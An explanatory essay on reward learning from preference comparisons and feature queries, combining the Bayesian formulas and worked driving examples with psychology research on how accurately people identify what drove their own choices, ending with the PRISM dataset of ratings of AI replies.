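# When people name the wrong features to explain their preferences to a learning system

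## What does a learner do with the feature a person names?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system estimates what a person wants from their behaviour or answers, so nobody has to program the goal by hand. Engineers use it when people can recognise a good result more easily than they can describe one. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car may feel that a ride is too hurried, but few passengers could write a formula that trades speed against the distance to the truck ahead. Many reward-learning systems therefore show people two options and ask which they prefer. Some also ask which feature of the options decided the choice. A correct answer speeds up learning, but an incorrect one gives the system false evidence about what the person wants.

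A *feature* is a measurable property of an option. For a car learning how one passenger likes to travel, the options are short drives, and the features include the car's speed and the gap it keeps to other cars. A *reward function* is the rule the learner uses to score options. It is usually a weighted sum, in which the learner multiplies each feature by a number, called its *weight*, and adds the results. The weight is how much one unit of the feature adds to the reward. A passenger with a weight of 2 on the gap and 0.5 on speed would give up four units of speed for one more unit of gap. Sensors or a simulator supply the features, but the learner has to estimate the weights.

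A learner can let the passenger drive and look for the weights that best explain the driving. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) gives reasons to look for another method. Some tasks are hard to demonstrate, such as moving every joint of a robot arm in a smooth motion. People's own driving can also be a poor guide to what they want as passengers. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that people thought they wanted an autonomous car to drive like them but preferred a more defensive one.

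A *comparison* is easier for the person. The system shows two drives through the same traffic, and the passenger picks one. But with only two possible answers, each comparison yields at most one bit of information. Basu and colleagues therefore add a *feature query*, a question about which feature was most responsible for the preference. The passenger picks the *feature answer* from the list of features in the reward function. They call the two questions together a rich query.

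### From an answer to a change in the weights

The learner keeps a probability for every candidate set of weights. After each answer it multiplies the probability of each candidate by the chance that a person with those weights would have answered that way, and then rescales so that the total is one. This is Bayes' rule, and it needs a formula for how people answer. Basu and colleagues supply one for each question. For the choice between drives A and B it is

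P(choose A) = exp(b · R(A)) / (exp(b · R(A)) + exp(b · R(B)))

where R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of the two drives under the candidate weights, and b is the *rationality coefficient* for choices. The coefficient sets how reliably the person picks the option with the higher reward. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, describe the two ends of the scale: at 0 the person picks at random, and as the coefficient goes to infinity the person always picks the better option. In between, mistakes are common when the two rewards are close and rare when they are far apart.

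The formula for the named feature has the same shape:

P(name f) = exp(c · w(f) · |d(f)|) / sum over all features i of exp(c · w(i) · |d(i)|)

Here d(f) is the difference between the two drives on feature f, w(f) is the weight of that feature, and c is a second rationality coefficient that applies only to feature answers. Multiplying w(f) by d(f) gives the feature's contribution to the gap in reward. If both drives keep the same distance from other cars, that distance cannot explain the passenger's choice, even if the passenger cares a lot about it. The feature with the largest contribution is the *decisive feature*. The passenger names features at random when c is 0 and always names the decisive feature when c is infinite.

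Basu and colleagues treat the two answers as independent once the weights are fixed. They present this as a design choice that allows a person who picks the worse drive by mistake to still name the feature that mattered most. The drawback is that the formula takes the absolute value of d(f), so it counts the size of a feature's contribution but not its direction. Suppose drive A keeps a larger gap, drive B is faster, and the passenger picks A. "Speed" can still be a probable answer under the formula, even though speed counted against A. They mention a stricter alternative that would condition the feature answer on the choice and also require the named feature to favor the chosen drive.

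The formula also mishandles negative weights. As printed, it multiplies the weight by the absolute value of the difference, without taking the absolute value of the weight. A passenger who dislikes speed has a negative weight on it, so the formula makes "speed" an unlikely answer just when speed mattered most. With a weight of −2 on speed, 0.5 on the gap, one unit of difference on each and c equal to 1, "speed" gets a probability of about 0.08. This may be a slip of notation, because the expression that Basu and colleagues use to fit the coefficient to people's answers puts the weight inside the absolute-value bars too. The two versions agree when the weights are positive.

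### One answer, worked through

Suppose the learner has narrowed its hypotheses about its passenger to two and assigns them equal probability. The cautious hypothesis puts a weight of 2 on the gap to other cars and 0.5 on speed. The hurried hypothesis puts 0.5 on the gap and 2 on speed. The learner shows the passenger two drives, A and B, and A is one unit better on both features. Both rationality coefficients are 1.

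Drive A's advantage in total reward is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 under either hypothesis, so the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + exp(−2.5)), or 0.924. The passenger picks A. Because that choice was equally likely under both hypotheses, it doesn't help the learner tell which is true.

Now the passenger says that speed decided the choice. A cautious passenger would say this with probability exp(0.5) / (exp(0.5) + exp(2)), or 0.18, and a hurried passenger with probability 0.82. The ratio of these probabilities is exp(1.5), or 4.48, so the odds move from even to 4.48 to 1 in favour of the hurried hypothesis.

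| The passenger's answer | Probability if cautious | Probability if hurried | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses drive A | 0.924 | 0.924 | None |
| Names speed | 0.18 | 0.82 | 4.48 to 1 for hurried |
| Names the gap | 0.82 | 0.18 | 4.48 to 1 for cautious |

The gap and speed are *confounded* in this pair of drives because they vary together, so the learner can't use the person's choice to tell their effects apart. A different pair, with the larger gap in one drive and the higher speed in the other, would let the learner distinguish the hypotheses without a feature query. Feature answers help most when such pairs are scarce or the learner has not yet shown them.

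The size of the shift depends on the coefficient c, which sets how much weight the learner gives the answer. In this example the odds change by a factor of exp(1.5c), which is 1 (no change) at c = 0, 4.48 at c = 1 and about 42 at c = 2.5. If the passenger is in fact cautious and has named the wrong feature, the odds move away from the truth by the same factor.

The coefficient is hard to choose because only its product with the weights enters the formulas, so doubling every weight and halving the coefficient leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the usual comparison model sets it to 1, and that estimating it requires a calibration reward, which is a known reward function that people answer by so that their error rate can be measured. Ghosal and colleagues calibrated in this way, and argue that each kind of feedback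 needs its own coefficient because some questions are harder than others. They also found that overestimating the coefficient does more harm than underestimating it. When a person makes a mistake, the probability that the model assigns to that mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed coefficient rises. They studied demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, but the feature formula has the same exponential form, so the same applies when a person names the wrong feature.

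### Simulated passengers

Basu and colleagues first tested their method on simulated users with known weights. The reward function had seven driving features:

- closeness to the centre of the lane
- closeness to the edge of the road
- alignment with the road
- distance to other cars
- speed
- a preference for the right lane
- a penalty for reversing

The system drew its questions from a pool of 7,000. At each step it chose the question whose answer would, in expectation, remove the most probability from the candidate weights. The researchers repeated this for 20 different sets of true weights, with up to 40 questions each.

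With users who never made a mistake, rich queries beat plain comparisons on all four of the paper's measures. The advantage was very large for the probability the learner assigned to the true weights (F = 374) and small for the alignment between the true weights and the learner's best guess (F = 4.9). Rich queries also reduced regret, the true reward the car loses by optimising the learned weights instead of the true ones.

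For a more realistic test, the researchers ran a pilot with a few people and estimated the coefficients from their answers. The coefficient for feature answers was 3.8. The coefficient for choices was surprisingly different in the two conditions, at 1.6 when people answered comparisons alone and 5.65 when a feature query came with each comparison. For two drives one unit of reward apart, people would choose correctly 83% of the time with the first coefficient and more than 99% of the time with the second. Naming a reason may make people look harder, and most of the pilot users thought it had improved their comparisons. But the system also selected different questions when it asked about features. It favoured pairs of drives that differ on very few features, to make the feature answer useful, and such pairs are easier to compare anyway. Simulated users with realistic noise again taught the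 learner faster through rich queries.

Basu and colleagues tested what happens when the learner misjudges how reliably people name features. They fixed the learner's assumed coefficient for feature answers at 2.5, kept the simulated users' choices free of error, and varied the users' actual coefficient for feature answers from 0 (random) to infinity (perfect). With random answers, the learner did about as well as it would have with comparisons alone. Perfect answers gave it the full benefit of feature queries, and performance otherwise fell between these limits. This suggests that feature queries do little harm when the answers are bad.

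The reassurance applies only to random errors. In the two-hypothesis example, a passenger who answers at random names speed half the time and the gap half the time. One answer multiplies the odds by 4.48 and the other divides them by 4.48, so over many questions the feature answers cancel, while the choices continue to add information. But a cautious passenger who always says "speed", because speed is what they notice most, pushes the odds in the wrong direction with every answer. No setting of the simulated coefficient produces such a passenger, because lowering it makes mistakes more frequent but also spreads them over all the features.

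Ghosal and colleagues studied a related mismatch by simulating people with systematic biases and letting the learner fit its coefficient to their behaviour. The fitted coefficient reduced regret when the demonstrations came from short-sighted users, but not when they came from over-optimistic ones. A learner that knew the actual bias often did much better than one with a well-chosen coefficient. When a person keeps naming the wrong feature, the learner needs a different remedy, such as checking that feature against the person's choices.

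Basu and colleagues also let simulated users answer "I don't know" to the feature query when no feature stood out. With seven features, an even split gives each a probability of 0.143, and users skipped the question if every feature's probability was within 0.066 of that. For one set of true weights, averaged over 100 runs, allowing skips raised the final probability of the true weights from 0.012 to 0.016. The total probability of weights close to the truth rose from 0.6 to 0.8 (elsewhere the paper gives 0.9 instead of 0.8).

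Basu and colleagues then built the skipping rule into the learner, so that it would avoid questions the user was likely to skip. The probability of the true weights fell to 0.003 and that of the nearby weights to 0.23, about as poor as with no feature queries, even though the learner now had a more accurate model of the user. They suspect the cause is the rule for selecting questions, which is based only on how much probability an answer would remove and seems to combine badly with the skipping model. The result comes from a single set of weights, so it may not generalize. The option to skip also helps only people who know they are unsure, because someone who is confident in the wrong feature will not use it. The simulation could not show this limit.

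### Ten real passengers

The study with people had 10 participants, all students with at least a year of driving experience. Each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 rich queries, and could skip questions. The researchers learned one reward function from each set and showed each participant the two resulting cars in 10 new traffic situations. Participants chose the car trained on rich queries 74% of the time. They also rated it higher on whether it did what they wanted, whether it did what they expected, whether they would ride in it, and whether it balanced safety with efficiency. They rated the usefulness of the feature queries at 5.8 on a seven-point scale.

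This is good evidence that the whole procedure works for a short list of features that people understand, but weaker evidence that the participants named the right features. Nobody knew the participants' true weights, so Basu and colleagues could score only the resulting car, not the feature answers. The easier comparisons seen in the pilot may account for part of the 74%. An equal number of queries also did not mean equal work for the participants, since 20 rich queries can take 40 answers.

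### Earlier and later versions of the question

An older study, *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances* (Raghavan, Madani and Jones, 2006), did score people's answers. To train text classifiers with less labelling, the researchers asked people which words or short phrases would help to tell one category of document from another. Judging a word took about 3 seconds, and judging a whole document took about 14. To measure accuracy, the researchers computed the 20 most informative words for each task from a fully labelled collection. Of the words people marked as relevant, 58% were in the top 20, and people found 65% of the top 20. The corresponding figures for a classifier trained on 50 labelled documents were only 35% and 38%, so even imperfect human answers were useful early on. To allow for errors in the answers, Raghavan and colleagues multiplied the strength of the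 words people named by 10 and left the other words unchanged. Setting the other words to zero would have meant trusting the answers more.

Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration*, brought feature queries to robots. A robot learning to pour water could ask, for example, whether its height mattered at the start of the movement. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) had 12 people learn simple tasks from videos and ask whatever they liked, and 82% of their questions were about features. When 18 other people taught a robot, 13 judged its feature queries the smartest kind of question. Only 5 found them the easiest to answer, while 10 chose questions about whether a movement was correct.

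In both lines of work, the question was about the task. A researcher can check whether "hurricane" predicts a news topic by looking at the documents. Basu and colleagues ask people what caused their own preference. A researcher has no correct answer to check theirs against, and how well people know such causes is a question for psychology.

Later researchers have varied the question. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) describes a query that names one feature and asks in which of two situations the robot respects it better. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot name the features. It works out from earlier demonstrations which features the person taught poorly, asks the person to focus on those, and then presents a comparison. Their choice formula has a separate rationality coefficient for each feature. A coefficient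 of zero means the person did not attend to that feature, so the learner concludes nothing about it from the choice.

In a study with 12 participants, these instructions significantly improved the learned reward. But the researchers gave the robot the correct list of poorly taught features and told participants the goals, so the study tested directed attention rather than self-knowledge. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. In simulations with a single poorly taught feature, the benefit of the instructions peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the rest.

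### False naming, omission and vocabulary mismatch

A feature answer can fail in several ways, and they call for different repairs.

*False naming* means naming a feature that had little or no effect on the choice. The named feature is likely to be a *salient feature*, one that people notice easily whether or not it affects what they choose. A cautious passenger who picked drive A for its larger gap, but remembers the rush of acceleration, may answer "speed". The feature formula treats this as an occasional accident whose frequency depends on c.

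*Omission* means failing to name a feature that did affect the choice. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a neighbouring problem, in which a person sets the weights directly. The paper's term "feature query" means a request to set a few weights, not to name the cause of a preference. In the example, a designer named Alice is training a flight-shopping assistant. She wants cheap flights, and would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She enters weights for price and stopovers, sees the assistant pick the right flight, and considers the job done. The assistant never chose an overnight flight during training, so she didn't think to mention them, and it books one on its next purchase.

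The driving study also makes people omit some features, because each query accepts only one even when several contributed. These omissions are mild because the formula treats the unnamed features as smaller contributors to that one comparison, and later questions can reveal them. An omission is more serious when the feature isn't on the learner's list. No candidate set of weights then includes it, and more answers about the listed features cannot add it.

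*Vocabulary mismatch* means that the person's word and the learner's feature do not measure the same thing. The passenger says "safe", while the car has separate numbers for the gap to other cars and the distance to the road's edge. The mismatch can also start with the learner's features, which people may not understand. Cakmak and Thomaz warned in 2011 that a robot's internal variables, such as "orientation around the y-axis relative to an external coordinate frame", may baffle an inexperienced teacher. In the text study by Raghavan and colleagues, the string "ct" was a strong sign of a report on company earnings. One participant did not mark it as relevant because she did not realise it stood for "cents" until she read the documents. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes features people can understand, which was true of their seven but will not be true of features that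 a neural network extracts from raw sensor data.

These failures often occur together. If a passenger may give only one answer and says "speed" when the gap was decisive, they have falsely named one feature and omitted another. If a passenger means "safe" but has to choose from a list, they may pick the nearest entry, which looks to the learner exactly like false naming. In each case the learner records only one item from the list, and the formula treats it as a statement about the weights.

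## How well do people know which features drove their choices?

The formula for feature answers treats people as usually right about which feature decided a choice, with occasional slips. Psychologists have tested that assumption for decades, with results that seem to conflict. In some experiments people credit causes that had no effect and deny the ones that did, while in others they report with high accuracy how much each of nine features counted. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the kind of cause the researchers asked about. People are good at judging the influence of a short list of features they have just compared, and bad at identifying influences they would never suspect.

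### Measuring self-insight

To check the accuracy of a self-report, researchers need a separate estimate of which features drove the person's choices. They commonly show the person many options that vary on several features (psychologists usually call these attributes), record the choices or ratings, and find the weights that best reproduce them, called the *inferred weights*. They also ask the person how much each feature counted, which gives the *stated weights*. Psychologists call the agreement between the two *self-insight* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992, *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*).

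The usual measure of agreement between stated and inferred weights is their correlation, which is 1 when they rise and fall exactly in step and 0 when they have no linear relation. Even when the correlation is high, a person can still name the wrong feature. Suppose a passenger's choices imply weights of 0.9 on the gap to other cars, 0.8 on speed, 0.1 on lane position and 0 on distance to the road's edge, and the passenger states 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The correlation is 0.98, but when two drives differ by one unit on every feature, the gap affects the choice most and the passenger will name speed.

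Inferred weights are estimates too. If researchers collect too few choices, or make the wrong assumption about how people combine features, the correlation between stated and inferred weights falls even for someone with perfect self-knowledge.

A second method works for causes that nobody would think to list. The researcher changes one thing for only some participants, compares the two groups' responses, and asks participants whether that thing affected them. The comparison is good evidence of whether the change affected the group as a whole, but it doesn't show which individuals were affected.

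### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known case against self-insight rests mainly on experiments of the second kind. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also tended to favor those on the right. Nobody mentioned position when interviewers asked for reasons, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly whether it might have played a part.

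The researchers discovered the position effect by accident while trying, without success, to influence people through the smell of the garments. They could only guess at why position mattered. Perhaps shoppers hold off on the first things they see in case something better follows.

A learner using the feature formula would not be misled by answers about the stockings. The pairs did not differ in weave, sheerness or any other feature a learner might use, so every feature's contribution is zero, and the formula gives each answer the same probability whatever the person's weights. The answer "the weave" would therefore not change the learner's estimates. The nightgowns did differ, so when position decides the choice and the person sincerely credits the fabric, the learner will wrongly raise its estimate of how much fabric matters.

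Nisbett and Wilson also found the reverse error, in which people credit something that had no effect. They gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on the extract's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. In another experiment, 90 students watched a documentary, some of them while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one rating. Fewer students, 27%, wrongly blamed a badly focused projector.

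Nisbett and Wilson explain both errors in the same way. They argue that people explain their actions by judging how plausible each possible cause is, rather than by remembering how they made the decision. Their ideas of what is plausible come mostly from their culture. The weave of a pair of stockings is a plausible reason to like it, unlike the pair's position on a table.

If this is right, outsiders who took no part should give the same explanations as the participants, and should be right and wrong in the same places. Nisbett and a colleague, Bellows, tested the prediction by asking women to read the file of an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five things:

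- whether the file described the applicant as attractive
- whether it gave her superb academic credentials
- whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk
- whether she had been in a serious car accident
- whether the reader expected to meet her

The readers judged the applicant on four qualities and said how each factor had influenced each judgement. Outsiders who saw only a summary of each factor predicted its influence. The correlations were as follows.

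| Judgement | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers correctly identified which features influenced their judgement of intelligence, where everyone knows that credentials ought to count, but had almost no idea what influenced the other three judgements. The outsiders were about as accurate as the readers on all four. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

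The result is less decisive than it looks in the table, because each correlation covers just five factors and uses averages over the whole group. The researchers could not estimate what had influenced any one reader, so a woman who knew that the spilled coffee had put her off would count as mistaken if most readers had not minded it.

Nisbett and Wilson raise some doubts about their own studies. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better at predicting what would influence the participants than the participants were at reporting it. Some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. A factor can also be a real cause but not the main one. In a further study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Across eight pairs, the memorised words raised the share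 of students who gave the target answer (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers. But a student who explained "Tide" by saying that it is the best-known detergent may have been naming the larger cause. In a feature query, people have to name only the largest contributor, so that answer would be correct.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, disputes the usual reading of the stocking study. It argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and introspection with later reasoning and recall. This may defend introspection, but it doesn't help a learning system, because people answering a feature query have to name a cause after they have chosen.

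Even in the 1970s, studies that compared stated with inferred weights suggested slightly better self-insight. Nisbett and Wilson discuss a 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein, which covered mostly clinical psychologists diagnosing patients from personality test scores and stockbrokers judging the soundness of shares. Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that self-insight was poor, with serious discrepancies in every study that allowed the comparison. Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that almost all the studies had found some agreement, which they attributed to training. A clinician has learned which scores should signal severe illness, and could probably state the weights before seeing any patients. They therefore proposed checking, as a control, whether people's stated weights predict their own inferred weights any better than the weights they would attribute to a colleague do.

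### A hundred choices between homes

Nearly fifty years later, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran large studies with a control of this kind and got a much more favourable result. Each participant made 100 choices between two options, using a table that compared them on nine features. In two studies the options were hypothetical homes to rent, with features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third they were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. The researchers recruited 300 people for each study, matching the US population on age, race and gender. They told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it.

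Morris and colleagues think earlier researchers underestimated people by assuming everyone scores options with a full weighted sum. Their models also allowed for three shortcuts: going by a single feature, counting every feature one cares about equally, or noting only which option is better on each feature and not by how much. Only 40% of participants used the full weighted sum.

For each person, the researchers correlated the nine stated weights with the nine inferred ones. The correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the participants in the home studies relied on a single feature and could get a near-perfect correlation by naming it. Leaving these participants out lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People also had some knowledge of the relative importance of their top features. Within each person's three most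 heavily weighted features, the correlations averaged 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42.

Participants knew less about how they chose. Between 35% and 47% of them correctly reported which of the three shortcuts they had and had not used, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

Specialists did not expect people to report their weights so accurately. Morris and colleagues described the home task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher, and senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. But the same experts predicted almost exactly what share of people would report their method correctly.

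As a control, Morris and colleagues showed each observer all the choices that one participant had made. The observers reported the weights they thought the participant had used and earned a bonus for accuracy. The participants had no such bonus, but their average correlation was still higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the observers averaged roughly 0.63 and 0.32.

The participants' advantage over observers matters more to a learner than the size of the correlation, because the learner also sees the person's choices. If people worked out their weights only by looking back at their choices, their answers about features would mostly repeat evidence the learner already had, and the learner should not count them as separate evidence. But participants were more accurate than observers, which suggests that they know something their choices alone do not reveal. Morris and colleagues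 think this knowledge probably comes from introspection. They cannot rule out private memories or personal theories, such as a belief that one would hate a small home, but people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate than others.

### Parents choosing schools

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) used a similar design in *Parental rights or parental wrongs* and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. In one of their four studies, 202 parents of high-school-aged children each made 14 choices among three hypothetical schools. The schools varied on seven features, including the graduation rate, the average score on a college admission test and the share of students from racial or ethnic minorities. The parents then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each feature and rated each feature's importance to them from 1 to 9.

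The average correlation with the inferred weights was 0.54 for the percentages and 0.39 for the importance ratings. Even parents with perfect self-knowledge would not have reached 1, because the procedure for estimating weights adds error. The researchers estimated a realistic ceiling by simulating respondents who chose strictly by the parents' stated weights, then analyzing those choices the same way. The simulated respondents averaged 0.77. The parents clearly fell short of that, but by less than a comparison with 1 would suggest.

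Cash and Oppenheimer also calculated how often the errors would change which school a parent picked. For each set of three schools, they compared the pick based on the parent's stated weights with the pick based on the inferred weights. The two picks differed in 16.41% of 2,828 cases. In their other studies the figure was higher, up to 20.63%.

Two unrelated methods of choosing among three schools would disagree about two-thirds of the time, so the stated weights contain a lot of information. But the 16% figure also includes easy cases, in which one school is better on most features and any sensible weights favour it. A learner that selects informative questions, as the driving system did, avoids such cases, so stated and inferred weights would probably disagree more often.

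The two teams' correlations are not directly comparable because Morris and colleagues correlated each person's weights across the features, while Cash and Oppenheimer correlated each feature's weights across people. An invented example with three parents and three features shows how much the two correlations can differ.

| Parent | Inferred weights: graduation, test scores, diversity | Stated weights: graduation, test scores, diversity | Correlation for this parent |
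|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 30, 10 | 60, 30, 10 | 1.00 |
| B | 50, 40, 10 | 70, 20, 10 | 0.80 |
| C | 70, 20, 10 | 50, 40, 10 | 0.80 |

The three parents know what parents in general care about but are wrong about how they differ from one another. All three know that graduation counts most for them and diversity least, so each parent's stated weights correlate highly with their actual weights. But parent C, who cares most about graduation, states the lowest weight for it, and parent B, who cares least, states the highest. Across the parents, the correlation between stated and actual weights for graduation is −1.

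The better figure to use depends on what information the learner already has. If it has none about what passengers want, even general knowledge is useful. If it already has a good estimate of the typical passenger's weights, it needs information about how this passenger differs, and Cash and Oppenheimer's figures are more relevant. But general knowledge cannot fully explain Morris and colleagues' results, because the observers had it too and did worse.

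### What separates the studies

In the home and school studies, researchers asked only about the features in the table. Morris and colleagues also put the two homes in random order, so any pull towards the option on one side would average out and not lower anyone's accuracy. A participant could score 0.86 and still be as unaware of the effect of position as the people who chose the stockings. The results are compatible because the home and school studies tested whether people can rank the listed causes, while the stocking study tested whether they can detect an unlisted one.

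Nisbett and Wilson expected people to identify the causes of their choices accurately when those causes are noticeable and plausible, and when few other plausible candidates had no effect. Studies with a table of features meet the first two conditions by design but violate the third. For example, a person who chose homes by size alone had eight other plausible reasons on the list. Most people who relied on one feature still identified it, which is hard to explain if people only judge which reasons are plausible.

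People's accuracy may also depend on whether the question is about recent choices or general attitudes. In all four school studies, the importance ratings agreed less well with the inferred weights than the percentages did. This is only weak support, because the difference was not statistically significant in any single study and the two questions used different scales. Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped over time, because people forget what was in front of them and fill in what is usually there. A feature query comes immediately after the choice, which should help.

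In other respects, a feature query is harder than the task Morris and colleagues set. Their participants read the value of every feature in a table, but a passenger watching two drives or someone comparing two replies from an AI system has to notice the features unaided. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less aware of features that nobody spells out for them.

Participants in these studies also described a hundred choices at once, while a feature query asks about a single choice. This doesn't matter for someone who always decides by the same feature, because that feature is decisive whenever the options differ on it. But someone who weighs several features has to work out which one contributed most to this choice, and that depends on how much the options differ on each. None of these studies measured how well people do that, so their evidence on single-feature answers is indirect,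 even for lists of familiar features.

### Why people name the noticeable feature

When people name the wrong feature, they tend to pick one that seems plausible. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, in which people had to bring together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier wandered past and casually set a cord in motion. Most then found the solution within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third credited the hint. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which he had shown to be no help. All of them said that the twirling weight had helped and that the moving cord had not. The useless hint looked more like the solution because it included both a weight and a cord.

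Speed has a similar advantage over the gap when a passenger explains a preference between two drives. People feel acceleration and readily accept speed as a reason for unease. A large gap is mostly the absence of something, such as a truck close ahead. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to overlook such causes, because things that did not happen come to mind less easily than things that did. If they are right, cautious passengers will tend to name speed too often and the gap too rarely.

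A list of features reminds people of influences they would otherwise leave out, but it also prompts them to credit features that had no effect. In the word-pair study, almost no one volunteered the memorised words as a reason, but about a third agreed, when the researchers asked, that the words had probably had an effect. Their answers did not match the words' actual influence. For some target words nobody credited the pair, and for one the number who credited it was 2.4 times the estimated number it had influenced. Nisbett and Wilson think people are especially likely to give false credit to background conditions, such as the noise of the saw, when prompted. Few people would think of these conditions on their own, but they sound like obvious causes once someone mentions them. A designer who adds features to the list may therefore reduce omissions but increase false naming.

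#### An overall impression can colour the features

People's general opinion of an option affects how they perceive its parts. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, participants watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half coldly. Most people in the first group found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most in the second found them irritating. Both groups denied that their liking for him had affected how they rated these qualities. Those who saw the cold version reversed cause and effect, saying that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

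This effect applies to the passenger but not to the car's sensors. Suppose drives A and B have the same speed, but A keeps a gap one unit larger. A cautious passenger picks A because B came too close to a truck. The bad impression also makes B seem fast, so the passenger gives speed as the reason.

With the two hypotheses from the earlier example and a coefficient of 1, the feature formula gives this answer a probability of 0.12 if the passenger is cautious and 0.38 if the passenger is hurried. The answer therefore favours the hurried hypothesis by about 3.2 to 1. The choice of A favours the cautious hypothesis by only 1.4 to 1, so the learner wrongly favours the hurried hypothesis overall, even though its sensors show that the speeds were equal. The formula allows for a slip, but assigns it a higher probability when the person cares little about the gap.

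#### An important feature need not be the decisive one

A person can also easily mistake the learner's question, "Which feature was most responsible for your preference?", for "What do you care about most?" The two questions have different answers when the options barely differ on the feature the person cares about most.

Suppose a cautious passenger puts a weight of 2 on the gap and 0.5 on speed, and drive A is better than the other drive by 0.2 units on the gap and 3 units on speed. The gap contributes 0.4 to the difference in reward and speed contributes 1.5, so speed is decisive. The passenger says "the gap" because they look for safety in any drive.

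This kind of false naming is much less harmful. The formula gives the answer a probability of 0.25 if the passenger is cautious and 0.003 if the passenger is hurried, so the learner moves sharply towards the truth about the passenger, even though the answer was wrong about this pair of drives. The answer still causes a problem when the learner considers a finer range of weights. On this pair, the gap would be decisive only for someone who weighted it more than 15 times as heavily as speed, and the true ratio is 4. A passenger who names the gap after every comparison will therefore look far more cautious than they are. The driving system reduced this risk by favouring pairs of drives that differed on very few features.

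By contrast, a passenger who names speed because it was vivid may be wrong about what decided their choice between the two options and about how much they care about each feature.

#### People seldom say that they don't know

Nisbett and Wilson observe that people who can't explain how they remembered their mother's maiden name will fluently explain why they like someone. They also accept that some participants may have responded to what the experimenter seemed to expect, especially in studies of factors that had no effect. A feature query creates the same expectation because it presupposes that one of the features was responsible.

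Nisbett and Wilson predicted, but did not test, that people feel most certain about a cause when there are few candidates, when these are easy to notice and plausible, and when the person has seen them accompany the same outcome before. All of these conditions can hold even if the candidate had no effect. A short menu of familiar driving features meets most of them, so a passenger who picks the wrong feature may be too confident to use an option to skip.

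People who believe they know themselves well don't seem to be more accurate about what drove their choices either. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. The researchers tested several traits as predictors of accuracy, including reasoning ability, attention, experience with the kind of choice and people's ratings of their insight into their own thoughts. None predicted it after correction for the number of tests. A learner therefore gains little by asking people how well they know themselves when deciding how far to trust their answers about features.

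## Do people's stated reasons match what they reward in AI responses?

People comparing two AI replies have no table of features like those in the home and school studies. Their stated priorities and reasons are a poor guide to which measurable features, such as reply length, correlate with high ratings. But this mismatch doesn't show that they are wrong about what they value.

Most of the evidence comes from PRISM, a public dataset that links what people say they want from AI systems to how they rate real replies. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, describe how they recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023. Participants first used sliders to say how important it was to them that replies had certain attributes, which are broad qualities rather than measurable features. Seven of these came up again later:

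- factual and informative
- helpful and relevant
- well-written and coherent
- safe
- creative and inspiring
- covering several viewpoints
- reflecting the participant's own values

Participants then held about six conversations with language models. Up to four models answered the first message in each conversation, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. After the conversation, participants rated the best of these first replies on the same seven attributes. They also rated how much each attribute had mattered to their choice, using statements such as "I chose this response because it was well-written". These ratings resemble answers to a feature query, but participants rated all seven reasons instead of picking one, and did so only after the conversation.

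Kirk and colleagues noticed that these reasons correlated only weakly with the priorities people had stated in the survey. The working paper *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines this mismatch using 29,347 replies from 21 models that 1,396 of the participants had rated.

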